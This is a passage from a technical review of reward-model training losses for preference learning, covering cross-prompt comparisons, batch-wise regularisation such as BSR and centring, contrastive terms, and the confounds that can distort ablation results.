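*FoMo* (Lew, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences. The team trained networks to predict how different two images look to people, using labels produced automatically with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture over 50 steps. They added noise to a reference image, as if returning it to one of those steps, and let the model finish the picture again. Because the model settles coarse structure before fine detail, restarting at an early step changes most of the image, while restarting late changes only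 details. The restart step therefore measures how far the new image is from the reference, and the team used it to label 480,000 image pairs.

Whole-batch training needs these labels to be comparable between unrelated images, so the team tested this with people. In each of 250 questions, participants saw two image pairs with different references and chose the pair that looked more alike. Across 5,713 responses from 28 participants, people agreed with the labels 90.2% of the time. Agreement was 64.3% when the restart steps were within 10 of each other and at least 97% when they were more than 20 apart. These results directly estimate how often comparisons between unrelated images are correct. Developers don't have such an estimate for inferred comparisons in text preference data.

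The team then trained with three losses. The whole-batch loss applies the logistic loss to every combination of two image pairs in the batch, the pairwise loss compares only two variants of the same reference image, and regression fits each label directly. The table shows Spearman correlations with human judgements on PIPAL, a benchmark of distorted and restored images, averaged over five training runs. LPIPS-Alex is an older convolutional network, and DINOv3 is a transformer.

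| Labels | Network | Whole batch | Same reference only | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart step | LPIPS-Alex | 0.733 | 0.592 | 0.390 |
| Restart step | DINOv3 | 0.697 | 0.614 | 0.695 |
| KADID-10k ratings | LPIPS-Alex | 0.625 | 0.611 | 0.577 |
| KADID-10k ratings | DINOv3 | 0.309 | 0.145 | 0.298 |

Whole-batch ranking came first in every row, including the two with human ratings. It beat same-reference comparisons by 0.014 to 0.164. With DINOv3, though, regression did almost as well as whole-batch ranking and much better than same-reference comparisons. Regression makes no comparisons, but it uses the common scale of the labels. For that network, most of the gain may therefore come from information about how images with different references relate, which the same-reference loss does not use, and little from the number of comparisons.

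Lew and colleagues also varied the batch size:

| Batch size | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct comparisons | 120 | 496 | 2,016 | 8,128 | 32,640 |
| LPIPS-Alex | 0.719 | 0.729 | 0.733 | 0.728 | 0.712 |
| DINOv3 | 0.479 | 0.650 | 0.696 | 0.705 | 0.707 |

DINOv3 improved greatly up to a batch size of 64, but gained only 0.011 between 64 and 256. LPIPS-Alex peaked at 64 and lost 0.021 by 256, even though the larger batch gives 16 times as many comparisons. The improvement at small sizes may also come from training on more images, because the team trained its models for about 240,000 updates and a larger batch uses more images in each update.

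### Asking annotators to compare across prompts

With text, developers could get real labels for comparisons across prompts by asking annotators to make them. Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt. They also argue that labels for these comparisons are likely to be better, because annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, and two responses from the same language model to the same prompt often are.

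In the worked example from Sun and colleagues, the annotator is again right with probability σ(βΔ) when the true values differ by Δ, and the true values of responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with variance s². Annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly if β²s² is 1, 72.5% if it is 2, and 77.8% if it is 4. If the average value also varies from prompt to prompt with variance s², comparing responses to different prompts has the same effect as doubling the variance within one prompt. With β²s² = 1, comparing across prompts would therefore raise the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 72.5%. They also prove that comparing across prompts never lowers expected label quality when the values for each prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution and the annotator's accuracy rises with the difference in value at a diminishing rate.

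One experiment tested the idea with a fixed budget of 40,000 annotations, using an existing reward model as the annotator. In one condition, the annotator compared two responses to the same prompt. In the other, it compared two randomly chosen responses, each together with its own prompt. Each trained reward model then picked the best of 500 responses to a prompt, and the measure was the true score of its pick. Comparing across prompts gave better results on both datasets, across the six language models that wrote the responses and the three kinds of reward model. The pick depends only on how the reward model ranks responses to the same prompt, so the gain did not come simply from learning which prompts tend to get better answers.

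In a further experiment, the extra variety mattered most when the paired responses were similar in quality. The team generated ten responses to each prompt and paired either the two middle-ranked ones or the best and the worst. With the middle-ranked pairs, same-prompt training often produced reward models that barely improved the chosen responses, and comparing across prompts helped a great deal. It made little difference when the pairs were the best and worst responses. Random pairs, the realistic case, were about as similar in quality as the middle-ranked ones.

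The simulated annotator makes the task easier than it would be for people. It has a score for every response to every prompt, and its accuracy depends only on the difference between two scores. A person asked whether a cake recipe is better than a proof has no such scale, and two people may disagree about what the question means. The experiment also replaces same-prompt annotations with new cross-prompt ones, so it supports collecting labels across prompts. Ordinary preference data doesn't include those labels, so a batch-wise loss on that data has to rely on guesses.

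### Treating everything else in the batch as worse

A study of card choices tests the guess directly. In the game *Magic: The Gathering*, players build a deck by repeatedly choosing one card from a pack of up to 15. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2024), in *Contrastive Learning of Preferences with a Contextual InfoNCE Loss*, trained networks to predict each choice, given the cards the player already had. They used about 5.7 million choices by experienced players and set aside 20% for testing.

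Standard InfoNCE treats a player's chosen card as right and the cards that other players in the batch chose as wrong. Those cards were usually not in the player's pack, so the player had not rejected them. The adapted version masks these comparisons and compares each chosen card only with the cards left in the same pack. The team also tried a version of InfoNCE that replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no classification for each combination, and an older loss that compares the chosen card with one rejected card.

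| Loss | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Standard InfoNCE | 54.24% |
| InfoNCE with separate judgements | 68.11% |
| InfoNCE with only the real choices | 68.80% |
| One random rejected card per choice | 67.23% |

Most of the 14.6-point gap between standard InfoNCE and the masked version probably comes from repeated cards rather than from inferred comparisons in general. The dataset has only about 250 different cards, so the same card is often the right answer for several players in a batch. If all cards were equally popular, a card chosen in a batch of 64 would have a 22% chance of being chosen again in the same batch, and popular cards recur more often. When a card recurs, standard InfoNCE counts it as both right and wrong for the same player. Separate judgements reduce this problem because a card can be right for several players at once. Bertram and colleagues attribute the gap to the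 many comparisons that the data do not support, but the version with separate judgements also compares cards from different packs, and it came within 0.7 points of the best result.

The masked version also includes the cards that players actually rejected, while standard InfoNCE uses only chosen cards as negatives, so its negatives rarely include weak cards. Text responses seldom repeat word for word, which removes one of these problems. A batch-wise loss on preference pairs also includes responses that were actually rejected. The card study shows that inferred comparisons can do severe damage, but 14.6 points is therefore a poor estimate of the damage to a text reward model.

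Some inferred comparisons are much safer than others. Kim and Baek first have a search system retrieve the top passages for a query, then ask a language model which of two retrieved passages is more relevant. Their loss ranks the preferred passage first, the other retrieved passage second, and the passages belonging to other queries in the batch last. It is the Plackett-Luce loss from the previous section, cut off after the first two choices:

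L = −log [e^(s⁺) / (e^(s⁺) + e^(s⁻) + N)] − log [e^(s⁻) / (e^(s⁻) + N)]

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the similarities of the two retrieved passages to the query, and N is the sum of the exponentials for all the other passages. The first term pushes the less relevant passage down, and the second pushes it back up to keep it above passages on other subjects. Kim and Baek report that this loss worked reliably across datasets, while the plain Bradley-Terry loss sometimes aligned the system poorly.

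The assumption is reasonable here because the loss scores every passage against the same query, and a passage about another question is very likely to be less relevant. The batch-wise losses at the start of this section score each response with its own prompt, so both responses in a comparison may be good answers. A reward model could copy the search approach by scoring every response against every prompt in the batch. However, search systems can represent queries and passages separately and then compare them with little compute, while a reward model reads the prompt and response together. With 64 pairs, it would need 8,192 forward passes instead of 128, and most of the new comparisons would only train it to score off-topic answers low.

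### Giving related prompts more weight

Developers can also keep the inferred comparisons and trust some of them less. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, do this when training a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Their loss compares every preferred response in a batch with every rejected one, but multiplies each difference by a weight that depends on how far apart the two prompts are in meaning:

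weight = e^(−distance/τ), scaled so that the weights for each preferred response add up to 1

Suppose a batch has three prompts, τ is 0.5, and the first prompt is at distance 0 from itself, 0.2 from a related prompt and 1 from an unrelated one. The weights are then 0.55, 0.37 and 0.07. A smaller τ concentrates the weight on the judged pair, and a very large one weights all the comparisons almost equally. A simpler variant gives the judged pair a fixed share of the weight and divides the rest equally among the other comparisons.

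The weights also address the offsets between prompts. The score in this kind of training includes a term that depends only on the prompt, which is hard to estimate and cancels within a pair but not between prompts. Yin and colleagues argue that similar prompts have similar terms, so they leave the term out and rely on the weights to limit the error. But similar prompts do not guarantee equally good answers. A rejected answer to "What is a prime number?" could easily be better than a preferred answer to "Are there infinitely many twin primes?", even though the questions are close in meaning. The method trains a language model rather than a reward model, so its results would not show whether the weights improve preference accuracy.

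### One image with two prompts

Text-to-image reward models allow another kind of comparison across prompts. An ordinary preference pair has one prompt and two images, and the images usually differ in style and visual flaws as well as in how well they match the prompt. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, add pairs with one image and two prompts, of which only one describes the image correctly. They call these CrossPairs. The loss is still Bradley-Terry:

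L = −log σ(r(image, correct prompt) − r(image, incorrect prompt))

Anything the image adds to both scores, such as its beauty, cancels out, so the model can lower the loss only by identifying which prompt matches the image. Each CrossPair also links the scores of two prompts, which ordinary preference pairs cannot do, and this comparison has a real label.

The team made 37,444 CrossPairs from existing datasets by turning correct descriptions into incorrect ones. They swapped the attributes of two objects, reversed relations such as "left of" and "right of", and changed counts by one. They mixed these with 119,765 ordinary pairs from ImageRewardDB, a dataset of human preferences between generated images, and trained a reward model from Qwen3-2B, a small model that handles images and text. For the ablation, they left out the CrossPairs and kept everything else the same. All results are accuracies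 in percent, and guessing gives 50%.

| Test | Without CrossPairs | With CrossPairs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB, human preferences | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Pick-a-Pic, human preferences | 63.2 | 63.6 |
| Visual understanding, average | 78.4 | 85.3 |
| MJ-Bench, match to the prompt | 62.4 | 68.0 |

CrossPairs made almost no difference to accuracy on general preferences. On the Pick-a-Pic test, it raised the number of correct judgments by two out of 500 pairs. The large gains were on tests of whether the model understands what an image shows. Qwen3-2B scored 85.4 on visual understanding before any preference training. Ordinary preference pairs lowered this to 78.4, and CrossPairs recovered nearly all of the loss. The recovery was uneven, as accuracy rose from 73.2 to 92.2 on one test of spatial position but fell from 78.9 to 74.5 on a test of spatial relations.

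The visual understanding tests have the same form as the CrossPairs, with one image and two descriptions, so some improvement on them is unsurprising. MJ-Bench is a better test because people judged which of two generated images fits a prompt. Accuracy there rose by 8.9 points on counting and 7.9 on spatial relations, which the CrossPairs target, and by 6.9 on actions, even though the CrossPairs don't target them.

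Since the loss stays the same, the improvement must come from the added data. To check whether the pair format contributes, Su and colleagues trained a model on the same sources reformatted as ordinary questions and answers, alongside the preference pairs. That model scored 65.2 on ImageRewardDB and 82.2 on visual understanding, 1.1 and 3.1 points below the version trained with CrossPairs. With a different base model, SmolVLM2, adding CrossPairs raised visual understanding from 69.4 to 73.6 and preference accuracy from 58.4 to 58.8.

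## Keeping the pairwise loss and adding a batch-level term

On ordinary preference data, a batch-wise loss has to guess which of two responses to different prompts is better. Developers can avoid the guess and still use the whole batch. They keep the pairwise loss for the judged pairs and add a term that shapes the scores, or the hidden states behind them, without assuming that any response would beat another:

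total loss = pairwise loss + weight × extra term

Setting the extra term's weight to zero leaves only the pairwise loss, so an experiment that varies the weight measures what the extra term contributes. It can't show whether another loss could replace the pairwise one. The extra terms described here contain no preference information, so a reward model trained on them alone would not learn which response is better.

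### Pushing a batch's scores towards a sum of zero

Hong and colleagues call their extra term batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, or BSR. For a batch of B pairs, it is the square of the average score:

L_BSR = [(1/2B) · sum of all 2B scores]²

Its weight, λ, is 0.001 in most of their experiments.

The four scores in the two-prompt example (2.0 and 1.0 for A, 0.5 and −0.5 for B) average 0.75, so the penalty is 0.5625 before weighting. Its gradient pushes all four scores down by the same amount. Lowering each score by 0.75 removes the penalty and leaves both differences at 1.0, so the pairwise loss stays at 0.313 and the accuracy at 100%.

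With λ = 0.001, the penalty in this example pushes each score about 360 times more weakly than the pairwise loss does. The penalty therefore matters only when the average score drifts far from zero. The pairwise loss allows this drift because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) observed the drift in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, where the scores of preferred and rejected responses both rose during long training runs while the gap between them hardly changed.

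### The argument from hidden states

Hong and colleagues had a different reason for the penalty. Leaving out the constant b, a score is the product of three quantities:

r = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the final layer's weight vector, ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state, and ψ is the angle between them. The pairwise loss keeps falling as score differences grow, and they can only grow if at least one of these quantities changes.

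The weight vector hardly grows. Its gradient is the model's error multiplied by the distance between the two hidden states. This product stays small because the hidden states are close together early in training, when the error is large, and the error has shrunk by the time they are far apart. In the experiments, ‖w‖ started at about 1 and stayed there. The distance between hidden states grew instead, much more for some pairs than for others. Hong and colleagues argue that scores then depend too much on the length of the hidden state, which can vary unpredictably on new data. In reward models trained with BSR, the lengths of the hidden states varied less, and their range stayed similar on unfamiliar prompts and responses.

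The measurements support this account better than the mathematics does. Differentiating the penalty formula printed by Hong and colleagues gives a gradient proportional to the batch average, which is the same for every response. They instead write the gradient for each response as proportional to that response's own score, which would pull extreme scores towards zero. Under the printed formula, if the average is positive, the penalty pushes down even a response whose score is already very negative. Scores of 12 and 11 for prompt A and −11 and −12 for prompt B would produce no penalty, because they average to zero. The gradient they describe belongs to a different penalty, the average of the squared scores, which would also shrink the differences within pairs. Either BSR limits the spread of hidden states indirectly, perhaps by preventing a shared drift, or the training code computed something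 other than the printed formula.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar data

To test the penalty, Hong and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses to each prompt, written by 17 language models. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human annotators. The training set had 51,200 prompts with two responses each, and there were four test settings:

- In-domain: the other two responses to the training prompts.
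- New prompts: different prompts, with responses from the same 17 models.
- New responders: the training prompts, with responses from four other models.
- Both new: different prompts, with responses from the four other models.

The table shows results for the plain loss, then with BSR added. The in-domain column is preference accuracy, and the others are Kendall correlations with ArmoRM's ranking. If there are no ties, a 0.02 rise in correlation means one more pair in every hundred is in the right order.

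| Base model | In-domain | New prompts | New responders | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.813 → 0.813 | 0.616 → 0.620 | 0.512 → 0.525 | 0.507 → 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.842 → 0.842 | 0.684 → 0.685 | 0.560 → 0.562 | 0.557 → 0.557 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.848 → 0.849 | 0.679 → 0.702 | 0.620 → 0.640 | 0.609 → 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.850 → 0.854 | 0.705 → 0.720 | 0.592 → 0.599 | 0.587 → 0.611 |

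BSR did better in 15 of the 16 comparisons and worse by 0.0002 in the other. This is convincing evidence that BSR helps, but the largest gain is equivalent to only about 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. The gains were mostly larger on unfamiliar data than on in-domain data, as expected from the argument. Changing the responders reduced every model's performance by far more than the difference between the two losses.

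One alternative in the same experiment tested class-wise training by adding cross-entropy on each response to the Bradley-Terry loss. It did worse than the plain loss in all 16 comparisons. Hong and colleagues expected this because the added terms reward large scores, but the result also fits the objection that "preferred" and "rejected" don't mean "good" and "bad". They did not test a loss that compares responses across prompts, so their results don't show whether BSR is better than the batch-wise losses in the previous section.

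Another alternative divided each score difference by √((r⁺)² + (r⁻)²), which removes any benefit from large scores. It did worst in every comparison. The resulting ratio cannot exceed 1.41, so the model cannot give an annotator's choice a probability above 0.80, however clear the preference.

### A trade between hard and easy comparisons

Hong and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Skywork preference data and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the content and style of answers separately. The worse answer has the more elaborate style in the hard comparisons, while the better answer has it in the easy ones. The figures are accuracies in percent.

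| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain loss) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

A larger penalty raised hard accuracy by up to 7.9 points and lowered easy accuracy by up to 6.5, so overall accuracy barely changed. The reward model seems to have relied less on style without getting better at judging content. Hong and colleagues emphasise hard accuracy because RM-Bench's developers found that it predicts the quality of a language model trained with the reward model, while easy accuracy hardly does.

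The plain model in the table is the Skywork team's released version, which Hong and colleagues did not retrain, so differences in the training recipe could have affected the comparison. They probably had little effect, because the model with the smallest penalty scored almost the same as the released one, and the trend continues across the three models that Hong and colleagues trained.

### What changed in reinforcement learning

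Hong and colleagues also used their reward models to train a language model, Qwen2.5 1.5B. In a first test with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen reward models, the language model's score from the reward model it was trained on kept rising with both versions. Its score from ArmoRM, the stand-in for true preference, stopped improving halfway through training with the plain reward model but kept rising with the BSR one.

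The second test used the 8-billion-parameter models, with λ = 0.001. GPT-4 compared the resulting language models' answers with reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with a length-corrected win rate.

| Language model | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2,247 |
| Trained with the plain reward model | 8.41% | 2,180 |
| Trained with the BSR reward model | 9.02% | 1,337 |

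The paper reports a 7% relative improvement in win rate, which is an absolute difference of 0.6 percentage points. The 39% reduction in length compared with the plain reward model is much larger. It fits the RM-Bench results, since a reward model that gives less weight to elaborate style puts less pressure on a language model to write long answers.

Centred scores alone cannot explain these results. RLOO, the reinforcement learning method, generated two responses to each prompt and judged each by its reward minus the other's, so any constant added to both rewards cancels, as it does in preference accuracy. If BSR caused the improvement, it must have changed what the network learned during training, beyond shifting all its scores by a constant.

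### Centring each pair

Common training software offers a similar penalty that works on one pair at a time. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) introduced it as

L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + η · (r⁺ + r⁻)²

where η is a small weight. The purpose was to combine several reward models, for example by taking the lowest score that any of them gives a response. Suppose one model scores two responses 5 and 4, and another scores them 1 and 2. The lowest score always comes from the second model, simply because its zero point is different. After centring, the scores are 0.5 and −0.5 from the first model and −0.5 and 0.5 from the second. The lowest score is now −0.5 for both responses, which reflects the models' disagreement.

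In the two-prompt example, the scores in pair A sum to 3 and those in pair B sum to 0, so centring lowers only A's scores. The next table shows the smallest change to the scores that brings each penalty to zero.

| Response | Original score | BSR | Centring each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, preferred | 2.0 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| A, rejected | 1.0 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| B, preferred | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| B, rejected | −0.5 | −1.25 | −0.5 |

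BSR leaves A's rejected response above B's preferred one, while centring puts it below. Centring doesn't compare responses across prompts, but it pulls every pair towards the same midpoint, which pushes two usable recipes towards the same average score as two failed proofs. The scores therefore share a zero point but don't measure quality across prompts.

The two penalties also differ greatly in strength. Let m be the average of all scores and v the variance of the pairs' midpoints. Averaged over random batches, the penalties are

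BSR: λ · (m² + v/B)

Centring: 4η · (m² + v)

BSR mostly controls the overall average and hardly affects the offsets between prompts. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, a guide to the company's TRL training library, recommends η = 0.01 for centring, which is off by default. At that setting, centring penalises differences between midpoints about 5,000 times as strongly as BSR does with λ = 0.001 and batches of 128. Neither penalty limits the gap within a pair, since scores of 50 and −50 sum to zero.

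There is little evidence that centring improves accuracy, though it was not designed to. *BaseReward* (2025), which studies reward models for images and text, tested weights from 0 to 0.1 for the centring term and left it out of its default recipe.

### Contrastive terms on hidden states

Wang and colleagues used the rest of the batch to adjust hidden states instead of scores. In their plain reward model, the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses overlapped heavily, so they added a contrastive loss to separate them. This early attempt used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

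Their simplest version uses SimCSE, a method for learning sentence representations. The network reads each response twice, and each time dropout switches off a random 5% of its internal values. This gives two slightly different vectors for the same text, h and h′. The loss pulls them together and pushes h away from the vectors of the other responses in the batch:

L_i = −log [e^(sim(hᵢ, h′ᵢ)/τ) / sum over all j of e^(sim(hᵢ, h′ⱼ)/τ)]

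Here sim is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and τ is the temperature. The formula is InfoNCE applied to representations instead of scores, and it uses no preference labels.

Suppose a response has a similarity of 0.9 to its own second vector, 0.8 to the other response to its prompt, and 0.1 to each of two responses to another prompt. With τ = 0.1, the loss is 0.31, and nearly all of it comes from the other response to the same prompt. The term therefore mostly separates responses that the network represents similarly. The pairwise loss gives such pairs weak updates, which NormBT addresses by reweighting them. But SimCSE also separates two answers that differ only in wording.

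A second variant applies the same loss to the preference differences h⁺ − h⁻ and h⁻ − h⁺. It pulls the two dropout versions of each difference together and pushes differences from separate pairs apart. This may work against the pairwise loss, because the final layer can order every pair most easily if all the differences h⁺ − h⁻ point in a similar direction.

Wang and colleagues also tried SwAV on both responses and differences. SwAV assigns vectors to learned clusters and trains the network to predict one dropout version's cluster from the other. They weighted the contrastive term by 1 for SimCSE, 0.1 for SwAV on responses and 0.5 for SwAV on differences.

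They do not report preference accuracy for any of these reward models. Their evidence comes from a two-dimensional plot and from reinforcement learning. In the plot, SimCSE reduced the overlap between preferred and rejected responses. During reinforcement learning, rewards rose more steadily with the contrastive reward models, and GPT-4 judged the resulting language models slightly better on 100 helpfulness prompts and 100 harmlessness prompts. Applying SimCSE to the responses themselves worked best overall.

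The comparison also changed more than the contrastive term. The contrastive reward models were trained in batches of 16 and the others in batches of 32, so the contrastive models were updated twice as often in one pass over the data. Their pairwise loss also covered the extra dropout versions of each response. Either change could have contributed to the small improvement.

### Later results

An added term can target a known weakness. *reWordBench* (2025) trains a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. The model's accuracy then fell less when the test inputs were reworded, except on safety prompts, which the training data did not explicitly include. A language model also judged the outputs obtained with this reward model to be better. The method needs a paraphrase of each response but no assumption about other prompts.

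BSR was still used as a comparison method in 2026, when Lin, Wei and colleagues trained reward models with five losses, including BSR and the plain loss, in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*. They replaced the usual labels with probabilities. For every loss, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the version with ordinary labels, but the size of the score differences changed much more. With BSR, the differences averaged 93% of their usual size when each probability stayed with its own pair, and 83% when the team shuffled the probabilities among pairs. With the plain loss, they averaged 90% and 82%. Reward models with nearly equal accuracy can therefore produce quite different scores. Each percentage is relative to the same loss with ordinary labels, so they can't be used to rank BSR against the plain loss.

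## Whether the loss explains the differences that ablations report

When one loss scores higher than another, the formula is only one possible cause. A new loss can also change how many comparisons enter each training step, how large the updates are, which data the model can use, and sometimes the network's input. Each of these can affect preference accuracy as much as the formula. Chance also contributes, because an ablation usually tests a few trained models on a limited number of pairs.

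### More comparisons in each step

With 64 preference pairs in a batch, a batch-wise loss uses 4,096 comparisons, while the pairwise loss uses 64. More comparisons reduce the noise in the gradient, which could raise accuracy even if comparing responses across prompts had no other benefit.

The noise falls by less than these numbers suggest, because the comparisons share responses. Suppose the B preferred and B rejected responses in a batch are independent draws. The gradient from one comparison varies with the preferred response (variance a), the rejected response (variance b) and the particular combination of the two (variance c). The variance of the average gradient is then

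B comparisons, using each response once: (a + b + c)/B

All B² comparisons: (a + b)/B + c/B²

If B is 64 and c equals a + b, using all 4,096 comparisons roughly halves the variance, as would doubling the batch size with the pairwise loss. The calculation is only a rough guide, because the two responses in a real preference pair share a prompt and are not independent.

Researchers could separate the effect of the number of comparisons from the effect of the kind of comparison by keeping the responses in each batch fixed, adding cross-prompt comparisons a few at a time, and also training the pairwise loss with larger batches. *FoMo*'s batch-size study cannot separate these effects because its larger batches also contained more images.

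### Learning rate and batch size

In plain stochastic gradient descent, each update is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate, so multiplying a loss by 10 has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 10. If a developer sums the 36 pair losses from a ranking of nine responses instead of averaging them, the updates become 36 times larger. AdamW removes most of the effect of a constant factor, but losses also differ in how quickly their gradients shrink during training. For example, the hinge loss has no gradient on a pair once the preferred response's score is far enough ahead, while the Bradley-Terry loss still has a small one. A learning rate that suits one loss may therefore not suit another.

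Learning rate and batch size can matter a great deal. In *SmolTulu*, Alrashed (2024) trained two small reward models with different values for these settings, but with the same preference data and pairwise loss.

| | RM-1130 | RM-1207 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00004 | 0.00000075 |
| Batch size | 4 | 8 |
| RewardBench, average | 72.43 | 58.59 |
| RewardBench, chat | 94.13 | 83.52 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 43.64 | 44.74 |
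| RewardBench, safety | 75.54 | 64.59 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 68.01 | 54.71 |
| UltraFeedback test pairs | 73.17 | 61.66 |

The difference of 13.8 points on RewardBench is more than twice the 6.2 points that separated cross-entropy from the plain pairwise loss in the Skywork-Reward ablation. Alrashed attributes it to the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which was 107 times higher for the better model. A simpler explanation is that the other model's learning rate, which was 53 times lower, was too low for it to learn much. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because it changed both settings and trained each model once. The paper also doesn't state whether the two models started from the same checkpoint. Still, a comparison of two losses could produce a large gap because one of the models was trained with an unsuitable learning rate.

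### Tuning only the favoured loss

Researchers who propose a new loss have a reason to try many settings for it and may run the baseline only once, with standard settings. The new loss can then score higher because it was better tuned, or by luck, since the best of several noisy results tends to overstate how good a method is. Suppose ten settings of a new loss are all as good as the baseline, and scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of the ten will beat a single baseline run by 1.7 points on average.

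Giving each method the same search budget removes this advantage. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which compares ways of choosing the response pairs to annotate, did this for all the selection methods that rely on its uncertainty model. The best settings differed between methods, so a single shared configuration would have favoured some of them. However, the team chose the settings for its final reward models by average score on RewardBench 2, which it also used to report results. Choosing settings on separate validation pairs would avoid inflating the reported scores.

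A weak baseline is sometimes visible in the results, as when *EditReward*'s regression model did worse than the untrained model on two benchmarks.

### When a new loss changes the data

Different losses need different kinds of labels, and converting the labels can change what the model learns from. If annotators rate four responses to a prompt 4, 3, 3 and 1, regression has four targets. A pairwise loss has five comparisons, because one of the six pairs is a tie. Leaving out that pair discards the information that the two responses are equally good.

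Converting pairs into good/bad labels can also create contradictory labels. If a ranking puts A above B and B above C, then across the three pairs A gets two good labels, C gets two bad labels, and B gets one of each. The pairwise loss can fit all three comparisons, but cross-entropy on the labels pulls B's score towards 0, even if B is an excellent answer that lost to a better one. The result then depends on how often each response appears in the data as well as on the loss.

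Some conversions also discard information. For example, Han and colleagues kept only one response from each pair, and Sheng and colleagues left ties out of their pairwise baseline.

### Reading both responses at once

Architecture is the easiest of these causes to mistake for the loss, because "pairwise" can also mean that the model reads both responses together. Such a joint model usually trains with the same logistic loss as a model that scores responses separately. If s is the model's evidence that the first response is better, the loss is

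−log σ(s) if the annotator preferred the first response

−log σ(−s) if the annotator preferred the second

A reward model that scores each response separately computes the margin s as r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), which gives the Bradley-Terry loss. A joint model reads both responses and computes s directly, and researchers then call the same formula binary cross-entropy. If the correct response trails by 1, both models have a loss of 1.313 and a gradient of magnitude 0.73 with respect to s. But the joint model can compare the two responses in detail and represent cyclic preferences, which separate scores cannot represent.

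Three projects compared the two architectures:

- Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained a model to reward robots by watching videos of their attempts at a task.
- *ReinDriveGen* judges the quality of vehicles in generated driving videos.
- *CharacterFlywheel* judges chatbot replies, using models that both started from Llama 3.1 70B and trained on the same data.

| Task | Measure | Separate | Joint |
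|---|---|---|---|
| Robot videos | Kendall correlation with the true quality order | 0.325 | 0.643 |
| Robot videos | Correlation between predicted progress and time | 0.862 | 0.945 |
| Vehicle images | Accuracy on test pairs | 91% | 95% |
| Chatbot replies | Accuracy where three annotators agreed | 70.9% | 72.9% |

The joint model did better each time, but the gains on robot videos are hard to interpret. If there were no ties, the Kendall correlations would mean that about 66% and 82% of pairs were in the right order. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the joint model, 0.655 and 0.948. The model's rewards come from an output that estimates progress from one video at a time, and comparing two videos is an extra training task. The table therefore doesn't show how often the comparison output picks the better video.

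The separate version may also have been a weak baseline. Liang and colleagues report a Kendall correlation of 0.292 for a model trained only to predict progress, without comparisons or failed attempts. Adding joint comparisons, still without failed attempts, raised this to 0.507. The separate scorer reached only 0.325, so it gained little from its comparisons. Separate scoring may be weaker in itself, or the settings may have suited the joint model better. The team took most of its settings from earlier work and did not search extensively for better ones.

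The "joint" and "separate" models in *ReinDriveGen* are more alike than their names suggest. Both use the same frozen network to turn each image into a vector, without access to the other image. They differ only in the small network on top, which receives both vectors in the joint model and one in the separate model.

The separate model is also at a disadvantage because its last step is a logistic function that maps every score into the range from 0 to 1. The loss then applies a second logistic function to the difference between the two scores. That difference can never exceed 1, so the model cannot give a correct choice a probability above 0.731, and its loss on a pair cannot fall below 0.313.

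Confident errors are also hard to correct. If the preferred image scores 0.01 and the rejected one 0.99, the loss gives each score a gradient of magnitude 0.73. But the function that squeezes scores between 0 and 1 is almost flat near those limits, so the gradient that reaches the layer below is only 0.007, about a hundred times smaller. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model with unlimited scores doesn't have this problem. Some of the four-point gap could therefore come from this design choice rather than from reading the images together.

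The training pairs probably also favoured direct comparison. The team made the worse image in each pair by giving its video generator less guidance, so both images show the same vehicle in the same frame, and a joint model can compare matching details. Two text answers to a question may have no matching parts.

*CharacterFlywheel* offers the closest comparison for text. It trained both kinds of model on three versions of the data, each of which handled disagreements between annotators differently. The joint model led by 1.5 to 2.0 points on unanimous test labels each time. This suggests that reading both replies helps modestly, although the paper doesn't report repeated runs. None of the three comparisons tests a class-wise loss.

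### Chance in the test set

Even if two reward models differ only in their loss, a small gap in accuracy may depend on which pairs happen to be in the test. Suppose the test has 1,000 pairs, and the models are both right or both wrong on 900 of them. Only the other 100 pairs affect the gap. If one model is right on 55 of these and the other is right on the remaining 45, the gap is 10 pairs, or 1 percentage point.

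The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary between test sets of this size, is approximately

√(number of pairs on which exactly one model is right) / number of test pairs = √100 / 1,000 = 1 percentage point

The 1-point gap is therefore no larger than its standard error. Two equally good models would split the 100 pairs at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. A 60–40 split gives a 2-point gap, about two standard errors, and a gap at least that large would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

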